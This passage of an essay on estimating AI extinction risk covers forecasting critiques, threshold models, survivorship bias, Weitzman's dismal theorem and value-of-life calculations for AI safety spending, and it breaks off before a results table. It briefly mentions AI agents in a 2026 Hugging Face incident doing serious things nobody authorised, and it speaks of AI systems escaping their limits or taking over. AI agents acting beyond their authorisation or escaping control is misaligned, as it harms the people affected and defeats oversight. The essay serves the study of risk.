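Small losses are good evidence about large ones if the same process causes both. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor call asteroids the best example. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency of impacts changes with their energy, so they can estimate how often very large ones occur. Data from nuclear tests help show how large an impact must be to darken the skies and ruin the world's harvests.

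None of this is available for AI. Suppose that AI accidents killing at least 1,000 people happened once a decade, and that their sizes followed a power law. If every tenfold increase in deaths made accidents ten times rarer, one that killed 800 million people would happen about once in eight million years. If every tenfold increase made them only about three times rarer, it would happen about once in 9,000 years. Accidents killing at least 10,000 people would happen about every 100 years in the first case and every 32 years in the second, so it could take a century or more of records to tell which was right.

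Losses might also jump suddenly instead of following a smooth curve. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) describes a simple mathematical model in which losses are zero until some quantity, such as the computing power used in training or how independently a system acts, passes a critical level. Above that level, losses can be enormous. If AI works like this, years of harmless operation below the threshold are little evidence of what happens beyond it.

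Perrier argues that the chance of a very large loss is then almost the same as the chance of crossing the threshold. If so, a developer could limit the risk by keeping the quantity well below the threshold. But the proof assumes that the system's state grows without limit immediately past the threshold. In Perrier's main example, the change in the system grows with the square root of the distance past the threshold, so it starts at zero and a large loss requires going much further. If the chance of crossing is 10%, and one crossing in twenty goes far enough for a catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe is 0.5%.

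A weaker result still holds. If losses occur only past the threshold, a large loss can't be more likely than crossing it. That limit would be enough for a safety rule if anyone knew which quantity to measure and where the threshold was, but Perrier offers no data on either.

Some forecasters hope to learn from small losses. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI programs forecast disasters caused by AI, ranging from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the death of a tenth of humanity. The programs put the chance of the worst disaster below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. People will eventually be able to check the forecasts of smaller losses. A program that did well on those would deserve more trust about larger ones, but only if both had similar causes.

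Incidents can be more useful as evidence about single steps in a chain. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, someone might, to take illustrative numbers, raise Carlsmith's 65% for damaging power-seeking to 85%, because agents had done serious things that nobody authorised. That would raise the product of the steps from 5.1% to 6.7%. But OpenAI also contained the agents, so the same person might lower the 40% for humanity losing power to 30%, which would bring the product back down to 5.0%.

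### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor think that governments should not base policy on any existing probability of existential catastrophe from AI. Their case has six parts:

1. A government that restricts people's freedom has to justify the beliefs it acts on to people who reasonably doubt them.
2. A forecaster can justify a probability by pointing to similar past events, a reliable theory, or a record of good forecasts.
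3. No past events are similar enough.
4. Nobody has a theory from which to calculate the risk.
5. Nobody can show that they are good at forecasting events of this kind.
6. So governments can't justify restrictions by citing these probabilities.

An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form a reference class. People have suggested several reference classes for AI catastrophe, including animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. They accept that no event has a perfect reference class, and that AI catastrophe differs from car accidents in degree.

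A theory can replace past cases if the system is simple enough, as with asteroids. For AI, the main unknowns are technological progress and how people govern it. Researchers have tried to predict when AI will match humans by estimating how much computation the brain performs. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions behind these estimates far weaker than those behind asteroid forecasts, and add that the estimates don't address loss of control.

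Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records are a poor test of how well someone forecasts very unlikely events. They compare two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never forecasts below 1%, even when the true probability is one in a million. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, this error hardly affects her average score. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that she was worse under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

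These numbers depend on mixing rare events with ordinary ones. An examiner could look only at the events to which she gave 1%. If 300 separate events really had a 1% chance each, the chance of none happening would be only 5%, so a few hundred well-chosen questions could expose her mistake. But nobody could set hundreds of questions about AI extinction, and someone who judges other rare events well may know nothing special about AI. The claim that nobody has a relevant track record therefore still holds, though people can test forecasts of rare events more easily than the calculation suggests.

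Narayanan and Kapoor also list reasons why estimates may be too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to work on it, and a high p(doom) can signal commitment to AI safety. Some scoring rules also give an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster is better off choosing a higher number. Doing so is less of a fault than it seems, because a forecaster who wants a good expected score should report the mean of the possible probabilities, which is also the right figure for a single decision.

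In September 2026 millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely estimate the chance of extinction, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Narayanan and Kapoor reissued their essay in October. In the new preface, they say that today's estimates are no more rigorous than those of 2024. They add that they aren't accusing forecasters of trying to mislead, and that they think being quantitative is generally good; Narayanan advises the LEAP forecasting panel. They mainly want policymakers to understand that these probabilities don't come from a validated method, which seems to be true.

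### Acting without a number

It is less clear what a government should do once it accepts this. Carlsmith observes that our actions often amount to bets about the future even if we never make a forecast. Suppose a safety programme would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth of its current level, and the same money could save 80,000 lives elsewhere. If we count only the eight billion people alive today, the programme saves more lives on average than the alternative when the risk is above 0.01%. A government that rejects the programme solely to save more lives elsewhere is acting as if the risk were lower than that.

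Governments can have other reasons to refuse, such as respect for people's rights or doubt that the programme would work. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that help even if the risk is negligible. This avoids the problem for cheap measures with other benefits, like better computer security. The problem remains for expensive measures that are worth having only if the risk is high, because refusing those could also harm people.

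Narayanan and Kapoor reject restrictions on AI development and say that such restrictions are likely to increase existential risk. That is a claim about the probability of catastrophe under different policies, and it has no reference class either. They set aside reasons why forecasts might be too low because, they argue, people who want to limit freedom carry the burden of proof. This view about politics is defensible, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low.

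In 2024 they also advised anyone who did use the tournament forecasts to trust the superforecasters more than the AI experts. That advice now looks weaker, because results available by 2025 showed that the superforecasters had underestimated AI progress by more than the experts had.

A second reason to use numbers is that vague words hide disagreement. Carlsmith gave numbers because he thought phrases like "significant risk" would make it harder to argue productively. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts gave probabilities of extinction from 0.25% to 12%. They might all have called extinction "unlikely but serious", which would have hidden the fact that some thought it about fifty times as likely as others did. Harford says the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, saw the same problem in expert predictions that never defined the event or set a date.

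Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her p(doom) of 15% as techno-optimistic, while Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for a number about a thousand times smaller. People could see this disagreement because she had given a figure. With words alone, both sides might have called themselves optimists.

### An outsider's attempt

Gowers is an example of a well-informed non-expert trying to form a view. He didn't know how worried to be, so he joined the advisory panel of the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which his fellow mathematician Jacob Tsimerman founded in 2026. He thinks of the debate as layers: the arguments that first occur to people, the common replies, the replies to those, and so on. He had noticed climate change deniers repeating objections that others had answered long before, and he realised that most of his own objections to AI risk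 had been answered too.

In a recorded conversation with Yudkowsky in January 2025, Gowers argued that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us. The usual reply is that a system can pursue an objective without wanting anything in the human sense. Carlsmith's chain, for instance, only requires systems that make and carry out plans. A sceptic can answer that companies may not need systems that plan, and Carlsmith gave this some weight when he put the chance of strong incentives to build them at 80%. Each reply may change one of the steps, so a beginner's estimate is likely to move a lot.

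Gowers also describes a bias towards low estimates. He had avoided reading about the subject because he feared it would give him responsibilities he didn't want. People who avoid the subject for this reason are probably missing from the communities that Narayanan and Kapoor suspect of exaggerating.

He says he is too uncertain to argue for any particular position. He could justify joining the panel without one, because his figure of eight million lives depends on how much mathematicians could reduce the risk, not on how large the risk is, as long as the reduction is possible. But nobody knows whether they can reduce it by 0.1 percentage points. If they had one chance in a thousand of doing so, and would otherwise achieve nothing, the expected number of lives saved would be about 8,000.

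In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, the blogger Liam Robins (2026) gives an estimate about five times the 3.38% he had given just over a year before. A careful person can learn enough in a year to justify a change that large, but someone whose estimate can move that far doesn't know it to two decimal places.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Any calculated probability assumes that the argument behind it is sound. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg put the possibility of a mistake into a formula:

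P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

X is the catastrophe, and A means the argument is sound. P(X | A) is the probability the argument gives for the catastrophe, and P(X | not A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is flawed.

In Bostrom's 2013 example, an analysis puts the risk at one in a billion, but nearly all of the total risk comes from the second term, which covers the possibility that the analysis is wrong.

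Allowing for mistakes in the argument can raise or lower an estimate of 5%, whereas it can hardly lower an estimate of one in a billion. Suppose Carlsmith's argument has a 70% chance of being sound, and the risk is 5% if it is. If the risk is 1% when the argument is flawed, the overall estimate falls to 3.8%. If it is 30%, the estimate rises to 12.5%.

Narayanan and Kapoor object that we can't use a model to work out how likely it is to be wrong, so the result is still a guess. This is true, but we can use the formula to work out how much confidence a claim requires. If the risk would be 1% were the argument wrong, anyone who claims a total risk below one in a million has to be at least 99.99% sure that their argument is sound, and few arguments about a new technology deserve that much confidence.

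### Why survival so far is weak evidence

Humanity's survival so far is weak evidence that the risk from AI is low, because capable chatbots have been in wide use for only about four years. If the risk had been 10% a year, humanity would still have had a 66% chance of surviving that long. Someone who initially thought a 10% annual risk and no risk equally likely should now put the probability of no risk at about 60%.

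Even this small change is disputed, because nobody would have survived to observe the alternative. Imagine 1,000 planets where AI is safe and 1,000 where it has a 10% chance each year of killing everyone. After four years, all of the safe planets and about 656 of the dangerous ones still have inhabitants, who all look back on a record with no catastrophe. Some philosophers conclude that these people can learn nothing from the record alone. Others reply that being a survivor is slightly reassuring, because more survivors live on safe planets than on dangerous ones.

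This problem, known as survivorship bias, doesn't affect every kind of loss of control. If AI systems had taken over without killing anyone, people would be here to see it, provided they could recognise what had happened, so the fact that it hasn't happened is ordinary evidence. Near misses are too, because people can count how often systems escape their limits and see how hard it is to stop them.

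The other difficulty is that the systems keep changing, which a longer record wouldn't solve. Four safe years with weaker systems are consistent with both Hubinger's worry about superintelligence and Huang's confidence, so they do little to settle who is right.

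## Weitzman's dismal theorem and its critics

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that a lack of evidence about a possible disaster can be a reason to spend more on preventing it, although people often treat it as a reason to wait. He proved that, under certain assumptions, people who have only limited data about a risk should put an unlimited value on protection against it, a result he called the dismal theorem. Other economists have disputed both his assumptions and what follows from them. The theorem has little bearing on human extinction caused by AI, but fat tails do matter for smaller AI disasters.

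### What a sure unit of future consumption is worth

Weitzman's model has two periods, the present and a future about two centuries away. Consumption per person is 1 today and C in the future. He writes C as exp(Y), so Y is the change in the logarithm of consumption. If Y is 0, people in the future will consume as much as people do today. If Y is −0.69, they will consume half as much, and if it is −4.6, they will consume 1% as much.

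Under the usual utility formula, an extra unit of consumption is worth C^(−η) to someone who consumes C, where η is the coefficient of risk aversion (also written γ). Since C = exp(Y), this value equals exp(−ηY). With η = 2, an extra unit is worth 10,000 times as much to people after they lose 99% of their consumption.

Nobody knows Y in advance, so people have to average over its possible values. The amount they should give up today for one extra unit that is certain to arrive in the future is

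price = β × E[exp(−ηY)]

where β is the discount factor on future utility. Weitzman uses this price as a measure of how much uncertainty about the future should worry people today.

If Y has a normal distribution with a known mean μ and a known standard deviation s, the average is

E[exp(−ηY)] = exp(−ημ + η²s²/2)

which is finite. With η = 2, β = 1, μ = 0 and s = 0.25, the price is 1.13.

But people have to estimate s from data, and their estimate may be too low. Even a small chance that s is much larger greatly raises the average price, because the formula squares s inside an exponential. With the other numbers fixed, the price is 7.4 when s is 1, about 3,000 when s is 2 and about 66 million when s is 3. A one-in-a-million chance that s is 3 would therefore add about 66 to the average price.

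### How the price becomes infinite

The rest of the derivation has four steps:

1. Before looking at any data, a person gives each value of s a weight proportional to s^(−k). A high k means a strong belief that s is small, but no value of s gets a weight of zero.
2. The person sees n past values of Y and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. The data make very large values of s unlikely, but their weight still falls only as a power law, s^(−(n+k)).
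3. The person averages the normal curves for all the possible values of s. The result is a Student-t distribution, which looks like a bell curve in the middle but has power-law tails. Far from the centre, its density is proportional to |Y|^(−(n+k)).
4. As Y falls towards minus infinity, exp(−ηY) grows exponentially while the probability shrinks only as a power law. The growth eventually outpaces the shrinkage, so the average is infinite.

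This happens for any positive η and any finite amount of data. A thousand observations give a thinner tail than ten, but it is still a power law. Weitzman showed that the result also holds when the starting distribution is uniform instead of normal. A uniform distribution rules out losses beyond a fixed multiple of s, but extreme losses remain possible because s itself has no upper limit.

### The floor on consumption

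An infinite price can't guide a decision, so Weitzman adds a floor. Below some level of consumption D people die, and he gives death a utility of zero. He ties D to a number λ which, like the value of a statistical life, measures how much consumption people would trade against a small risk of death. The link between the two is

D = [1 + (η − 1)λ]^(−1/(η−1))

With η = 2 this is 1/(1 + λ). A higher value on survival means a lower floor, because in this formula life today can be worth much more than death only if people could become much poorer before life was no better than death.

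Studies of how people value their own safety suggest a λ of about 100 times annual consumption, which puts the floor at about 1% of today's level. Weitzman thought λ should be higher for the survival of civilisation or life on Earth. If λ is 1,000 times annual consumption, the floor is about 0.1%. Stated exactly, the dismal theorem is that the price grows without limit as λ does, however much data people have.

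The table shows an example with η = 2, β = 1 and μ = 0. In the last column, people know that s is 0.25. In the column before it, they have estimated a scale of 0.25 from four observations (with k = 1). Consumption that would fall below the floor counts as equal to it.

| Floor, as a share of today's consumption | λ | Chance of reaching the floor, s estimated | Price, s estimated | Price, s known |
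|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 1 in 2,600 | 1.35 | 1.13 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 1 in 39,000 | 1.8 | 1.13 |
| 0.001 | 999 | 1 in 196,000 | 8.9 | 1.13 |
| 0.0001 | 9,999 | 1 in 620,000 | 210 | 1.13 |
| 0.000001 | 999,999 | 1 in 3.1 million | 380,000 | 1.13 |

Lowering the floor from 0.001 to 0.0001 makes an extra unit at the floor 100 times as valuable but reduces the chance of ending up there only by a factor of about three. For someone who lives on $50,000 a year, these floors are $50 and $5. Nobody could live on either amount, but the price is more than 20 times as high with the lower floor.

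More data would help a great deal in practice. With 30 observations instead of four, the price stays at about 1.1 until the floor falls to roughly 10^(−24) of today's consumption, a level with no real meaning. The price still goes to infinity as the floor approaches zero, but this matters only if λ is absurdly high. Weitzman accepted that ordinary cost-benefit analysis works when knowledge is plentiful compared with λ. He worried about risks where people know little and have a great deal to lose.

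### Nordhaus on how special the conditions are

William Nordhaus, who built one of the best-known models of climate policy, accepted the mathematics but doubted that it describes the real world. He explains the theorem with a building code in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010). Planners who prepare for a once-in-a-century earthquake might ban buildings within 100 metres of a fault. If they then considered ever rarer earthquakes, the best distance would usually approach a limit. Under the dismal theorem, it would keep growing, to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, without ever reaching a limit, so there would be no best distance.

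He argued that a fat tail alone does not make the price infinite. Weitzman applied a power law to the logarithm of consumption, which makes extreme poverty far more likely than a power law in consumption itself would. If the chance of consumption falling below a low level c is instead proportional to c^a, the price is finite whenever a is greater than η, so the theorem holds only with a very fat tail or very strong risk aversion.

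Nordhaus estimated the exponent a from data on 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Output per person fell by more than half in 1.1% of the ten-year periods. Using all falls of at least 15%, he estimated a at 4.2. He took 3 as a cautious value and concluded that the price would be infinite only if the risk aversion coefficient were at least 4, which he considered unrealistically high.

The evidence is less reassuring than he suggests. He seems to have confused the exponent for the density with the exponent for the cumulative probability, which is one higher. With an exponent of 3, the price becomes infinite once η reaches 3, not 4. For falls of more than 70%, he estimated an exponent of 2.36, give or take 0.75, a range that includes the value of 2 Weitzman used for η. The very worst observations all come from Liberia, so they are weak evidence about the rest of the world. Unlike the world as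 a whole, a poor country can also get aid and trade from abroad.

Nordhaus also objected to how Weitzman estimated his climate probabilities. Weitzman averaged the upper 5% points of 22 studies of climate sensitivity. This gives a study with little data as much influence on the tail as a study with plenty, so it can make the combined tail too fat. Nordhaus used ice-core records to argue that climate sensitivity can't be higher than about 12°C, which would cut off the tail.

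Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, replied that an upper limit on temperature does not limit the harm it does. In the standard models, people would still have something to consume if the average temperature reached the boiling point of blood. If consumption reaches zero at some possible temperature, expected welfare is minus infinity whenever η is at least 1, even if that temperature is very unlikely. But Millner agreed that the fat tail depends on how people represent ignorance. Maximum entropy, another common method of choosing the initial weights on s, gives a thin tail.

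### The $10 trillion asteroid

Nordhaus gives the example of an asteroid that might destroy all consumption but that people could deflect for $10 trillion. Under the utility formula without a floor, zero consumption is infinitely bad, so people should pay the $10 trillion even if the chance of a collision is 1 in 10^1,000,000. No society behaves like this, and a society that did could not afford anything else, because many other things also have a tiny chance of destroying the world.

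This is a decisive objection to the formula without a floor, but not to the version Weitzman recommended. With η = 2, people should give up at most a share

λq / (1 + λq)

of their consumption to remove a probability q of death. If λ is 1,000 and q is one in ten billion, the share is one ten-millionth. A world that consumes $100 trillion a year should then pay about $10 million to deflect the asteroid. To justify spending $10 trillion, λ would have to be about a billion.

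Weitzman also thought his theorem was a poor fit for asteroids, because astronomers can estimate the risk fairly well. He estimated that a climate catastrophe within two centuries was thousands of times more likely than a collision with a very large asteroid. But his argument gives no clear way to choose λ, and the floor doesn't solve the problem for anyone who thinks the end of civilisation is infinitely bad.

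### An infinite price for the first unit

Nordhaus pointed out that Weitzman's model contains no policies. If nothing people do can prevent the worst outcomes, those outcomes don't affect which policy is best, however bad they are. Other economists made the related point that an infinite price for the first unit of safe consumption doesn't mean people should save everything they have.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that people will have nothing in the future and a 99% chance that they will have as much as today. With η = 2 and no discounting, the first unit they store safely is infinitely valuable, because it might be all they have. Once they have stored some, the next unit is worth much less, so the best amount to store is about 13% of today's consumption.

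Millner replied that this assumes a perfectly safe way to store consumption. Spending on climate policy may only make extreme warming less likely, and he showed that welfare can then be infinitely bad under every policy. In one of his examples, consumption and the probability density of warming both fall with the square of the temperature. If no policy makes the tail thinner, the theorem applies to every policy once η is above 1.5. With a steeper damage estimate from Weitzman's other work, η only has to be above about 1.15.

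### Pindyck on bounded marginal utility

In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011), the economist Robert Pindyck argued that it makes little sense to assume an extra unit of consumption becomes infinitely valuable as consumption approaches zero. If this marginal utility has an upper limit, the amount society would pay to avoid a catastrophe is finite even with a fat tail. Depending on the limit, a thin tail can justify more spending than a fat one.

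A fat-tailed distribution puts more probability on the most extreme outcomes, so it must put less on others, which can include bad but less extreme ones. Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, gives figures for greenhouse gases that stabilise at the equivalent of 700 parts per million of carbon dioxide. The chance of at least 5°C of warming is 25% under his fat-tailed distribution and 29% under his thin-tailed one, while the chance of at least 10°C is 3.2% under the fat-tailed distribution and 0.1% under the thin-tailed one.

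Suppose warming of 5–10°C does one unit of harm, anything hotter does B units, and anything cooler does none. If B is 2, the expected harm is 0.282 under the fat tail and 0.291 under the thin one, so the thin tail is worse. If B is 10, the expected harm is 0.538 under the fat tail and 0.299 under the thin one. The two are equal when B is about 2.3. How much people should spend therefore depends on how much worse an extreme disaster is than a severe one, which can't be determined from the shape of the tail.

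Weitzman anticipated this objection in 2009. He agreed that setting a limit removes the infinity, but said the price would then depend on the limit, which nobody knows how to choose. The table of floors supports him, at least when there is little data. Pindyck's argument shows that the infinity isn't a reason to spend everything, but it doesn't establish what the limit should be.

### Millner on the welfare function

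Of the objections to the theorem, Millner found those about the utility function the most convincing. He suggested another formula,

U(c) = ζ(ν + c/η)^(1−η)

where ν is a positive number and ζ is a constant that makes utility rise with consumption. If ν is zero, this is the usual formula. If it is positive, both utility and the value of an extra unit stay finite at zero consumption, and risk aversion fades away as people approach it. In an example with a very fat tail, raising ν from 0.001 to 1 cut the price by a factor of about 100 million. Raising it further made little difference, so the answer doesn't have to be as sensitive as Weitzman feared. Someone still has to justify the choice of ν.

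Millner adds that when utility has limits, events below some probability can't change which of two policies is better. That threshold depends on the limits. With λ = 1,000, removing even a one-in-a-million risk of death is worth 0.1% of consumption, which could easily decide between two policies that are otherwise close.

A society's welfare can also be unbounded even when every individual's utility is bounded. Millner shows this with a population whose members differ in how much they fear poverty. Each person finds zero consumption only finitely bad, but there is no limit to how bad the most fearful find it. The sum of their utilities can therefore be minus infinity even though people still have something to consume. With his parameters θ = 1 and v = 0.1, this happens once consumption drops to about 27% of today's level. Millner argues that small asteroid budgets therefore don't show that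 society cares little about catastrophe, because the few officials who set them are unlikely to include the most fearful people. He acknowledges that the result may fail if there is a limit to how fearful anyone can be.

His last criticism matters most for extinction. He finds it absurd to imagine consumption falling towards zero without people dying. Weitzman's model has no population in it, so it can only describe the average utility of whoever is alive. If a disaster killed 99% of people and left the survivors as rich as before, average utility would be unchanged and the disaster would count as no loss.

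Adding up everyone's utility avoids this result but has a famous problem of its own, the repugnant conclusion. A huge population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives, as long as it was huge enough. Millner prefers a rule called critical-level utilitarianism, under which welfare is

N × (Ū − α)

where N is the number of people, Ū is their average utility and α is the level above which an extra life makes the world better. Extinction then has a value of exactly zero. Catastrophes also weigh less than in Weitzman's model, because as consumption approaches zero there are fewer and fewer people alive to suffer from it.

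### Weitzman's restatement

In his 2011 article, Weitzman said he cared more about the basic ideas than the particular mathematics he had used to express them. He described a race in the far tail between how fast probabilities fall and how fast damage rises. The tail that matters is that of the total welfare loss, after combining uncertainty about the climate with uncertainty about damage, risk aversion and discounting.

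This makes the claim weaker but easier to defend. Weitzman conceded that a fat tail for temperature isn't enough, because damage also has to rise steeply with temperature. In the standard model that he criticised, 10°C of warming reduces output by only 19%. If the economy grew by 2% a year for two centuries, that damage would leave people 44 times as rich as today instead of 55 times. This is the same as cutting growth from 2% a year to 1.9%, so even a fat tail would hardly affect the policy recommendations drawn from the model.

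Nobody has observed the damage from 10°C of warming, and Weitzman doubted that 19% was a reasonable guess. He argued that the results of a cost-benefit analysis should depend on how economists treat such outcomes, and that an analysis is suspect if they don't. His critics could accept this without accepting the theorem's infinite result. Nordhaus had already called the theorem a useful reminder to look carefully at the tails, although in his view "no loaded gun of strong tail dominance has been uncovered to date".

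### Extinction is a lump of probability

Weitzman's 2009 list of disasters whose worst case might be as bad as that of climate change includes "runaway computer systems", along with asteroids, pandemics, nanotechnology and others. He thought each might deserve its own application of the theorem, but he discussed only asteroids and genetically modified crops in any detail. He felt that none of the others was nearly as critical as climate change. Nordhaus also mentioned "robotic enslavement" as an exotic possibility that gives people a reason to pay attention to tails.

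AI seems to fit Weitzman's description of a dangerous case, because people have little relevant experience and no trusted theory that limits the damage. But the theorem also requires a range of ever worse outcomes, each less likely than the one before. That range ends at extinction, since nobody else can die, so all the probability of extinction sits at that single point.

If p is the probability of extinction, L is the loss it would cause, and X is the loss from AI if people survive, the expected loss is

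p × L + (1 − p) × E[X]

For a given p, the first term is the same whether losses from smaller disasters have a thin tail or a fat one, or such disasters never happen. If p is 5%, the term equals 5% of L. If no survivable outcome is worse than extinction, the whole expression can't exceed L, so it is finite whenever L is. Fat tails can affect the first term only through the estimate of p, for example if someone extrapolates from small accidents to extinction.

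When p is uncertain, only the average of its possible values affects the price, but when s is uncertain, the spread of its possible values matters too. In the earlier example, someone who thinks s is equally likely to be 0.25 or 3 gets an average price of about 33 million. If they knew s was 1.625, the average of the two, the price would be only about 200.

The price is also the wrong measure for deciding how much to spend on preventing extinction. It is high in bad futures because poor people badly need one more unit of consumption, but stored food or money is useless if nobody is left to use it. The right amount to spend depends on how much reducing p is worth.

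An economist could bring the infinity back by treating extinction as zero consumption under the usual formula without a floor. Millner showed that any positive probability of extinction then makes welfare infinitely bad if η is at least 1. But this result doesn't depend on fat tails, and it makes the formula useless for choosing between policies. No policy can reduce the probability of extinction to exactly zero, so the formula would rate every policy as infinitely bad.

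### What remains of the argument

Even if survival has a finite value, people may have reason to spend a great deal to protect it. In 2009, Weitzman calculated that with η = 2 and λ = 1,000, people should be willing to give up about 83% of their consumption to avoid a 0.5% chance of extinction. With λ = 100, the figure is 33%. The calculation uses λ and the probability of extinction, and doesn't require a fat tail or the dismal theorem. The economist Charles Jones's estimates of how much it is worth spending to reduce the risk from AI don't require the theorem either.

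So people who worry about extinction from AI don't need to defend the dismal theorem, and refuting it doesn't show that they are wrong. Weitzman's warning about λ still applies, because the answer depends heavily on how much survival is worth, and few people have a confident view about that.

A version of the theorem could apply again if L had a fat tail. Someone who cares about future people might think that extinction would most likely mean the loss of 10^16 lives, with a small chance of far more. If the possible number of lives grew faster than its probability shrank, and had no upper limit, the expected loss would be infinite even if p were tiny. Capping the value of the future or counting only people alive today would avoid this, but both choices are controversial.

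Weitzman's floor assumes that nothing is worse than dying. If AI systems could keep people alive in extreme misery, the scale of outcomes might also extend below this floor, and it would again matter how fast the probability of those outcomes fell as they got worse.

### Where fat tails still matter for AI

Fat tails matter most directly for AI accidents that people survive, such as a failure of the financial system or a long blackout. These accidents vary in cost, and their expected cost depends on how quickly they become rarer as the cost rises.

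The table shows how much AI accidents costing at least $1 billion would cost on average under three illustrative tails, if their costs follow a power law up to a limit of $487 trillion. Stix and colleagues used that figure as an estimate of the world's total wealth.

| A tenfold increase in cost makes accidents | Average cost per accident | Share of the average from costs beyond the first $1 trillion |
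|---|---|---|
| 100 times rarer | $2 billion | 0.05% |
| 10 times rarer | $14 billion | 44% |
| About 3 times rarer | $1.4 trillion | 96% |

The smallest accidents cost the same in all three cases, but the average cost differs by a factor of about 700. With the fattest tail, only about 3% of accidents cost more than $1 trillion, yet nearly all of the expected cost comes from losses above that level. An analyst with records of 20 accidents could easily have seen none that large, and the average of those records would then be far below the expected cost.

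If an insurer covered damage only up to $1 trillion per accident, its average payment would be about $2 billion with the thinnest of these tails and $62 billion with the fattest. With the fattest tail, the public would bear more than $1.3 trillion of the average cost of each accident.

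## How much it is worth paying to reduce the risk

Weitzman needed to know how much the survival of civilisation is worth, but he could only guess. Governments already have a figure for the value of an individual life, which they use to decide whether safety rules are worth their cost. Several economists have applied this figure to extinction caused by AI.

### The value of a statistical life

Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 to cut their chance of dying by one in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one life would be saved. The value of a statistical life (VSL) in this group is therefore $10 million. The newsletter Platypus Economics gives this example and applies the result to airbags, which cost Americans about $6 billion a year and save about 5,000 lives. That is $1.2 million per life, far less than the $10 million VSL, so airbags are well worth their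 cost.

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life (VSL) by asking people what they would pay for a little more safety, or by looking at what people do, such as buying bicycle helmets and smoke alarms or requiring higher pay for dangerous work. If workers want an extra $1,000 a year to accept an extra one-in-10,000 chance of death, their VSL is $10 million. Shulman and Thornley report in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that American agencies rely mainly on wages and European ones on surveys. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

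A VSL of $10 million is a value for small changes in risk spread over many people. It doesn't mean that anyone would accept death in exchange for $10 million, or could raise that much to avoid certain death. The VSL also depends on what people can afford. *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025) reports that European estimates are about half as large as American ones, but this doesn't imply that European lives matter half as much.

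### Jones's calculation and the comparison with Covid-19

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) multiplies a value of a statistical life of $10 million by a 1% risk of extinction to get $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of American GDP per head (about $85,000). People could pay this much because they would be protecting the rest of their lives, perhaps 40 years or more, and could spread the cost. Over twenty years, it comes to $5,000 a year, about 6% of GDP per head.

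That is the most people should pay to remove the whole risk. A programme that removes only a tenth of it is worth $10,000 per person.

Jones compares the risk from AI with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. People cut back economic activity in response, and the United States lost nearly 4% of a year's GDP. If Americans accepted that loss to limit a 0.3% risk, he suggests, they might reasonably spend a similar amount to reduce a risk from AI that many experts think is at least as large.

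The comparison is only a rough guide. About 1.3 million Americans died despite the lost output, so the 4% loss gave only partial protection, and nobody chose it as the right amount. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 0.3% risk of death is worth $30,000 per person, or about 35% of a year's GDP per head. Robert Hall, Jones and Peter Klenow estimated in 2020 that Americans should be willing to give up 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic, assuming a mortality rate of 0.44%. Chevalier adds that people who stayed at home during the pandemic mainly protected themselves, whereas a country that makes AI safer protects everyone.

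Platypus Economics reported in September 2026 that Jones was on leave from Stanford University and working at Anthropic, but had written his papers on AI risk before the move. Stanford's economic policy institute says he joined The Anthropic Institute, the company's research arm (SIEPR's *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force*).

### How the model works

In Jones's full model, people divide their income y between consumption and spending on safety, x, for a period of about ten years. At the end of the period AI either kills everyone, with probability δ(x), or the danger passes. People choose x to maximise

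u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

where V is the utility of the rest of their lives and β is the discount factor. They should keep spending until the last dollar costs as much utility today as it adds to the expected utility of the future:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

Here u′(c) is the utility of one more unit of consumption, and −δ′(x) is how much one more unit of spending lowers the risk. If s is the share of income that people spend on safety, the same condition becomes

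s / (1 − s) = ε × δ × v

where ε is the percentage fall in the risk when spending rises by 1%, and v is the value of a person's remaining life divided by their consumption. American consumption was about $56,000 per person in 2023, so a life worth $10 million is worth about 180 years of it. With ε at 0.01 and a 1% risk, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%.

This shortcut treats ε as fixed, but it changes as people spend more. For the full solution, Jones assumes that spending lowers the risk along a curve, which can be written as

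δ = δ₀ × [1 − φ + φ(1 − ξ)^X]

where X is total spending measured in years of GDP. The risk without any spending is δ₀. The share of it that unlimited spending could remove is φ, and ξ is the share of this removable part that one year's GDP would remove. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1% and both φ and ξ are 50%, so spending a whole year's GDP would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%.

The other baseline assumptions are a VSL of $10 million, a risk aversion coefficient of 2, a discount rate of about 1% a year and no weight on future generations. Jones reduces the value of a life to $7.5 million by the end of the ten years, because people will then have fewer years left. The table shows his results when he changes one assumption at a time.

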